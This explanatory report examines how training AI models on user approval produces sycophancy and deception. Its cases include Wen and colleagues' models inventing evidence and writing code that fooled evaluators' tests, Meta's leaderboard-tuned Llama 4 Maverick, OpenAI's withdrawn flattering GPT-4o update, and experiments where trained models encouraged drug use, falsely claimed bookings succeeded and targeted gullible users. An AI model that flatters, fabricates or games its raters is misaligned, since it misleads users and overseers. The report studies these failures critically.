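Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained one produced plausible statistics and internally consistent arguments. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up figures. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the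 untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This comparison indicates that the imperfect reward was at fault, not reinforcement learning in general. The same kind of test is needed to show that training for approval made fabrication worse.

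The experiment used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. Stronger models might answer such questions correctly, and people given an hour would have caught more of the errors. But the time limits were not unusually strict. Wen and colleagues point out that companies often rely on feedback from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

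Arena is the best-known source of such feedback, and a high ranking there is good publicity. In April 2025, when the site was called LMArena, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta boasted of a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

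The version Meta released to the public was different, and users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen in the leaderboard contests. Once LMArena added this version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The often-repeated figure of 32nd place comes from a user's post of 11 April, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

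Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality". LMArena replied that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement also reproduced by Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge the answers themselves, and promised to change its rules.

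A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of the model to rank near the top of the leaderboard. He said the released model had no such tuning and that people should be careful with benchmarks of this kind. Meta, he said, would judge its models mainly by how they performed in its products. He was treating the leaderboard as a poor measure of quality, although Meta had used the score to advertise the model.

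### What style control can remove

LMArena already had a tool for separating substance from presentation. With it switched on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β, and finds the set of strengths that best explains the votes. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

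P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The four z terms are the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages, and each γ is the weight of one of these differences. The calculation estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes, but the new ranking uses only the strengths. If a model wins mainly by writing longer answers, the length term accounts for much of its advantage and its estimated strength falls.

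Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so the length difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B) before a final scaling. Answers of 40 and 20 words give a difference of one third. Answers of 520 and 500 words are also 20 words apart, but few readers would notice that gap, and the difference is only about 0.02.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while the others were between 0.019 and 0.031. For two equally strong models, a one-unit lead on the scaled length measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same lead in lists raises it to just under 51%. In the August 2024 ranking, the adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from sixth to 11th, Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth.

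The regression can correct only for measured features. In 2025 Arena added emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to sort replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies usually lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies did better than expected, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Also controlling for these features lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 on the leaderboard and raised the plainer Claude 3.7.

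Controlling for length can also overcorrect. The votes come from ordinary use, not from an experiment that varied length while keeping content the same. As LMSYS acknowledges, an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, and the length term may then take away credit the model deserved. The style features also overlap. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because the list term picked up some of the effect of length.

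False statements are harder to correct for than either of these problems. If a voter believes an invented statistic in an answer of ordinary length and format, the style terms don't account for the vote, so the calculation credits it to the model's strength, as it would a vote for a correct answer.

The four measured features explain three places of Maverick's fall, which leaves a gap of 27 places between the adjusted experimental version and the released one. Tone and emojis probably account for some of that gap, and real differences in how well the two versions held a conversation may too. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because many models have nearly the same score. The episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model to win votes, but none of these rankings measured factual errors, so it does not show that the experimental version made more of them.

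### How the leaderboard works now

Under the policy that Arena updated in April 2026, a company that tests an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. The company must also make the model available to the public within two weeks of its score appearing. If the tested and released versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking, as it would have done with the Maverick entry.

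Companies may still test several versions in private and release the one that voters like best. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that each anonymous version collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the company withdraws it, and that the company then gets the results. Picking the best of several versions tends to favour one that was lucky in the voting. To allow for this, since September 2025 the site has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

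New votes correct a score that was raised by luck, but a version chosen because voters like its manner will keep its advantage. Arena does not regard that as a fault. The Decoder reported that when critics attacked private testing in 2025, Arena's team replied that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This argument is reasonable for a creative or conversational product, but weaker for medical or legal questions, where Wen and colleagues' results suggest that people may prefer answers with errors they can't detect.

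Arena now also uses its votes to train models. In October 2026 it reported that it had trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on five million votes and explicit quality criteria, raising it to second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. Since July the site has also ranked models using reward models trained on its votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. This is faster than waiting for people to vote, but it could exaggerate voters' tastes in the way Bharadwaj and colleagues described.

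Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It addressed accuracy most directly in July 2026, when it introduced a ranking that combines votes with checks of factual claims. Arena has labelled more than two million claims from about 170,000 contests. By default, factuality counts for 25% of the ranking and people's preferences for 75%. Arena expects the combination to keep inaccurate models from the top, along with models that avoid false claims but give people little help.

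A 25% weight on factuality may not be enough for every kind of question. In the lease example, a 75% weight on approval would still favour the agreeable wrong answer, by 0.68 to 0.55. Arena's calculation differs because it combines labels from many contests instead of adding up marks for one answer, and a model that often makes false claims would do worse across all of them. The check also covers only claims that credible sources on the internet can confirm or refute, which leaves out much personal advice. The factuality ranking was optional at launch, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) tells visitors to switch it on in the filter menu.

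## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that was withdrawn for flattery

OpenAI collects votes in ChatGPT, much like Arena's, and uses them to train its models and help decide which version to release. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users had liked the update in testing, but it made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### From rollout to rollback

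The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

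Users had meanwhile been posting examples. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recalls asking for feedback on ideas for an outline and getting replies like "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

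The problem went beyond compliments. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

An early theory was that the system prompt caused the flattery. Goldman quotes a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. The earlier instructions were to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the later ones were to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". But OpenAI had replaced the model as well as the prompt, so the comparison can't show that the old wording was the cause. The company later wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training.

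### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to a single reply. Users may later be irritated by praise they liked at first, and those who act on bad advice may not discover the problem until weeks after rating the answer.

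In its longer post-mortem, dated 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, better memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together these changes, including the thumbs signal, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, as extra weight on approval does in the lease example.

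OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not isolate one cause. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. The post-mortem includes no comparison of versions trained with and without each change. Researchers have isolated the effect of user feedback in controlled experiments with simulated users, but not for this update.

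Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously. They report that the teams investigating the update found a single cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This fits part of OpenAI's explanation, but the company's own statements are less definite.

User approval had also shaped GPT-4o long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, describes an earlier method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on it told the Journal that some colleagues had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. If their account is right, GPT-4o had already been trained a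 good deal on user approval before the thumbs signal added to that pressure.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The updated model generally did well on them, including the tests of behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that these evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

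OpenAI's release process included no direct test for sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines already discouraged it. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, but excessive praise for an ordinary business idea fits neither category. OpenAI had some tests for fabrication and deception as well, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

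The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If training on these ratings had made the model more flattering, users in the test would probably rate the flattery highly too. The test was therefore poorly suited to detecting whether the model had become more pleasant at the expense of honesty.

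The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. These are experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". According to the post-mortem, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and others said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

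### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the same decision from inside the company. Engineers made many versions of the update, and OpenAI chose the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety to test on users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track usage, and that some colleagues saw no reason to care about it. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said people return because ChatGPT is useful.

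In the newspaper's account, OpenAI used return visits to help choose between finished candidates, while the feedback in training came from exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions "usage patterns" only as one measure in its A/B tests. This evidence does not show that OpenAI trained HH to maximise return visits, but choosing the candidate with the most return visits can still favour a flattering model if flattery brings people back.

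The newspaper and OpenAI also differ on what the expert testers noticed. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but not that the hands-on testing had explicitly flagged it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the fault before launch and gave it too little weight. A better sycophancy test might then have helped mainly by turning the team's objection into a number that OpenAI could weigh against the A/B result.

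The A/B test may have accurately measured what users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and people who post complaints are not a random sample of users. Many others may have enjoyed the new personality or not noticed it. If so, OpenAI's mistake would have been to treat users' approval as sufficient evidence that the model was good.

The rollback did not fully remove the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version was a March update that staff called GG, and it was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding.

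### What is known about accuracy

OpenAI's two statements describe the withdrawn model's behaviour at length, but neither they nor the newspaper investigation gives its rate of factual errors. A model can praise a user excessively and still get dates, sums and legal rules right. The good results in mathematics and coding suggest that the update did not badly damage the model's ability to answer questions with definite answers, but they do not show how often it abandoned a correct answer to agree with a user.

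The closest evidence comes from earlier versions of GPT-4o. According to the Journal report reprinted by Low, versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on the leaderboard then called LM Arena did far better than expected. Training on these signals also produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in daily use. Wen and colleagues similarly found in their experiment that approval rose while correctness barely changed. But the Journal's sources gave no figures, and little improvement on the internal tests does not show that performance declined.

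The April update is therefore good evidence that a company can release a model because users like it, even though it gives worse advice and feedback, but it is weak evidence about fabrication.

### What OpenAI promised and later measured

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

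In its first statement, the company also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up because users have more time to discover bad advice, but it still measures approval, and a user who never discovers the mistake will remain satisfied.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training against sycophancy could backfire by teaching a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". OpenAI used this kind of training for its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. On a prepared set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on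 real traffic, sycophantic answers from the standard model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

These are large reductions, and the results on real traffic make it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to handle the prepared conversations. However, the card compares GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version withdrawn in April. It also does not report whether OpenAI scored answers in training with the same method it used to evaluate the finished model. If so, both training and evaluation could miss the less obvious flattery that worried Adler.

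The card also compares accuracy. A language model with web access checked factual claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. The share of claims with an error was 26% lower for the standard GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and 44% fewer answers contained a major error. When people checked the same claims independently, they agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the checking model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

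The gain was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without the web. Correct answers rose from 44% to 46% and wrong ones fell from 52% to 47%, so part of the improvement came from leaving more questions unanswered. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so these results can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from reducing sycophancy.

OpenAI's later tests focused more on distress and dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the original GPT-5 from August.

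The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, covers mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in simulated conversations, but has no separate score for sycophancy. On emotional reliance, the model did somewhat worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, though the difference was not statistically significant. The card is more detailed on factual accuracy, and reports significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts:

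- prompts that depend heavily on facts
- conversations that users had flagged for factual errors
- hard medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI uses feedback from the flagged conversations in a safer way. Users' complaints help it find likely errors, but a grading model with web access decides whether the new answer is correct. OpenAI also began adjusting its health test scores for length, because long answers can raise a score without being more useful. On the test for clinicians' questions, the adjustment lowered GPT-5.5 Instant's score from 40.7 to 38.4 out of 100, still ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant at 32.9.

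### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users disliked the less flattering replacement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In a public question-and-answer session, one user told Altman that strong bonds with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success" and described the model as a friend the upgrade had killed.

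OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and some preferred its warmth and conversational style. Both needs were reasonable, and OpenAI responded partly by letting users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily users would be hundreds of thousands of people. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

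### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI continued to train on what users like. The GPT-5 card describes a router, which chooses the model that answers each question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response, when they switch models and whether answers are correct. But the company told the Journal that it had adjusted post-training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on future models.

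In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo quoted in the Journal report that Low reprinted, he called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the rise in engagement. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable.

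This is a reasonable aim, and the GPT-5 results suggest that OpenAI can reduce sycophancy by training against it. But the spokeswoman did not say how much weight OpenAI now gives to feedback. A public sycophancy score for each new model would make it easier to judge whether the company is maintaining the balance.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits describe sycophancy as a defect in ChatGPT or as evidence of how OpenAI pursued engagement. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update cannot explain how those conversations began.

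In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, among other harms. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

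State governments have asked about engagement more directly. In June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena for documents as part of an investigation by several states. The subpoena covered model sycophancy and how the company maintains engagement, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had protections in place.

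Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The main allegation, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also argue that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", giving examples including dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence.

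These remain allegations, and the cases concern many models and kinds of harm. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause mental health crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. Internal records, such as the Slack discussions that employees described to the New York Times, could help settle the narrower question of whether OpenAI knew that particular versions were sycophantic when it released them.

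## Experiments that train models on simulated users and audiences

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update does not establish how much of the model's flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An experiment can isolate that effect by changing only the feedback. But training a model on real people's reactions for many rounds would be slow and expensive, and unethical if the model began to give dangerous advice. Researchers have therefore used language models to simulate users. These experiments can show what a model learns from a certain kind of feedback, but not how often real people give it.

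### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to please simulated users, who rated conversations from 1 to 10. They used four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do | Average rating, before and after |
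|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the habit | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Politics | Asks a question that hints at a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

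A copy of the original Llama model simulated the user in three of the settings. GPT-4o-mini did so in the advice setting because Llama's reactions there were not realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and the model being trained never saw the same one twice in a training run, so it could not memorise good replies.

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model held a batch of conversations, each from a new opening situation.
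2. The simulated users rated them.
3. The top sixteenth became thumbs-up examples, the bottom sixteenth became thumbs-down examples, and the researchers discarded the rest.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The next round used the updated model, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each example. This suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect, because users rarely compare two answers to the same question.

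The model had already had safety training, and it initially behaved well almost all the time in every setting except advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was thinking of taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it "a great idea". Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

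The booking results are the most relevant to accuracy. When the booking tool failed, the original model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After training, the model told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table, although the restaurant's system was down. Simulated users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. Training therefore rewarded the model for inventing bookings, which made it more likely to do so.

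### When only a few users reward harm

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is plausible for bookings, since no customer could see the error, but many people who discuss an addiction with a therapist want help to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore added users to the therapy setting who preferred sound advice. They called the users who rewarded harmful replies "gameable", meaning that a model can win their approval by harmful means. The model also received notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory might, which described gameable users as easily convinced by the chatbot and the new users as independent.

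Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice. One example used two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The trained model offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes about him described him as receptive to feedback, but told him to yell more often when they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

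Comparing the two training runs also helps to separate the effect of the feedback from that of fine-tuning in general, because both runs used the same starting model and method. The average rating from independent users fell from 6.8 to 1.4 when all the users in training were gameable, but rose slightly to 7.1 when only 2% were. Further training did not by itself make the model harmful to everyone, and the behaviour it learned depended on the mix of users in training.

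In the 2% run, the average rating from gameable users also rose, from 4.3 to 6.5. The new model would have scored higher in both groups in an A/B test that used such ratings.

A blog post with the same title as the paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of conversations in which a model can game user feedback may matter more than their share of the total. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training text mentions the city. Similarly, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could learn harmful behaviour from the thumbs-up ratings of a very small minority.

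In another test, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was the colour mentioned in their notes, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users linked to red faster than it had learned to target users whose notes called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that explicitly describing someone as gullible may prompt extra caution at first. The model was less precise when the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, behaving harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

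### Safety data and outside vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. First, they mixed existing safety data, including a public collection of preferences from Anthropic, into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests. One test measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. The original model scored 12%, and the therapy model trained with safety data scored 4%, although it still encouraged harmful habits. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored 10%, and its results on two sycophancy tests were also close to the original's. These tests contain no notes about gullible users, so they do not trigger the behaviour.

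In the second approach, an outside rater, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations chosen for training and vetoed those it judged harmful. The researchers had it judge harm using a simple question, a longer set of written principles, or a five-point scale on which any score above two led to a veto. A fourth version used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harm but failed in two ways, and no version was consistently best.

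In the therapy and politics settings, the rater caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. The conversations that passed included slightly indulgent replies that users rated above stricter ones, and training on them made the model more indulgent than any of these examples. By the end of therapy training, the rater was blocking nearly every conversation. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if training still rewards milder forms of the same behaviour.

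In the booking and advice settings, the rater missed much of the harm. It was shown the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception. It stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted two tickets for *Swan Lake* but worried that the ballet might be slow. Without mentioning that the ticket system was down, the model agreed that the pace "might not be for everyone" and suggested looking at other performances. A fact-check would find no error in that reply, but it misleads the user about why there are no tickets.

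An outside rater may be more useful for checking a finished chatbot's replies. In the therapy and politics settings, it would have blocked most harmful replies before users saw them, but it would have missed the subtler ones about bookings and advice.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning sign either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to plan its replies in a hidden scratchpad, the plans occasionally included a statement that it was exploiting a vulnerable user, but far more often they justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

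### Repeating the experiment with other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, then calculated the rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, between this gap and model size.

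Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy setting (correlation −0.84) but larger gaps in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). The difference seems to come from how the model learns about the user. Telling models that they were therapists made the larger ones more cautious. When models had to infer from a user's writing style that the user wanted validation, larger ones were better at detecting and exploiting that wish.

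The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues used KTO on the highest-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could strongly affect the model. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so the model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. Under this second method, the larger safety-trained models showed little or no harmful targeting in the therapy setting. Two models of similar size without safety training showed a great deal, so the protection came from safety training, not size alone.

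Eshuijs and colleagues also checked the language models they relied on. Three of the researchers rated 150 replies for harm without seeing the AI judge's scores. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). They compared the simulated user's ratings only with those of a second language model, and the two agreed poorly, so a different simulated user might have rewarded different behaviour.

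Some parts of the original experiment were also unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting consistently led to better ratings. Real customers would eventually find they had no table, but the training ended long before that could affect a rating. The experiment is strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to deceive people when deception earns better ratings, but it can't show how often deception earns better ratings in real products.

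### Competing for an audience

Chatbot users at least know what they asked for. A company that uses AI to write advertisements or posts has to win over people who never asked to read them, and the writer may gain from claims they can't check. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from such an audience. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks:

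- writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description
- writing a campaign statement from a candidate's biography
- writing a social media post from a news article

GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. El and Zou's examples are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages. Each persona commented on both and chose one. The researchers kept the message the majority chose and trained the model to write more like it, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

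A second version, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought. Training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log P(m | a) − λ · [log P(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log P(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m is the winner, and t₁ to t₂₀ are the 20 comments. P is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The first term rewards the model for making the winning message more likely, and the bracket rewards it for predicting the comments. El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. Training on comments is meant to help the model learn which part of a message worked, since a vote applies to the whole message.

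El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. GPT-4o looked for problems in the messages. The results for text feedback were:

| Model and task | Problem | Before | After | Relative change | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 50.5% |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 55.9% |
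| Qwen, elections | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, elections | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | 52.4% |

On social media, Qwen's win rate was 7.5 points above the 50% that marks a tie, while its disinformation rate nearly tripled. Llama also won more often on social media, but its disinformation rate fell. Populist language in the election task rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose for both models but stayed below 2%.

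The prompts instructed the models to stay truthful. The social media prompt, for example, asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". But training rewarded only the audience's votes. The audience saw the two posts but not the article, so an invented detail could lose a post votes only if it looked implausible.

### How large the effect is

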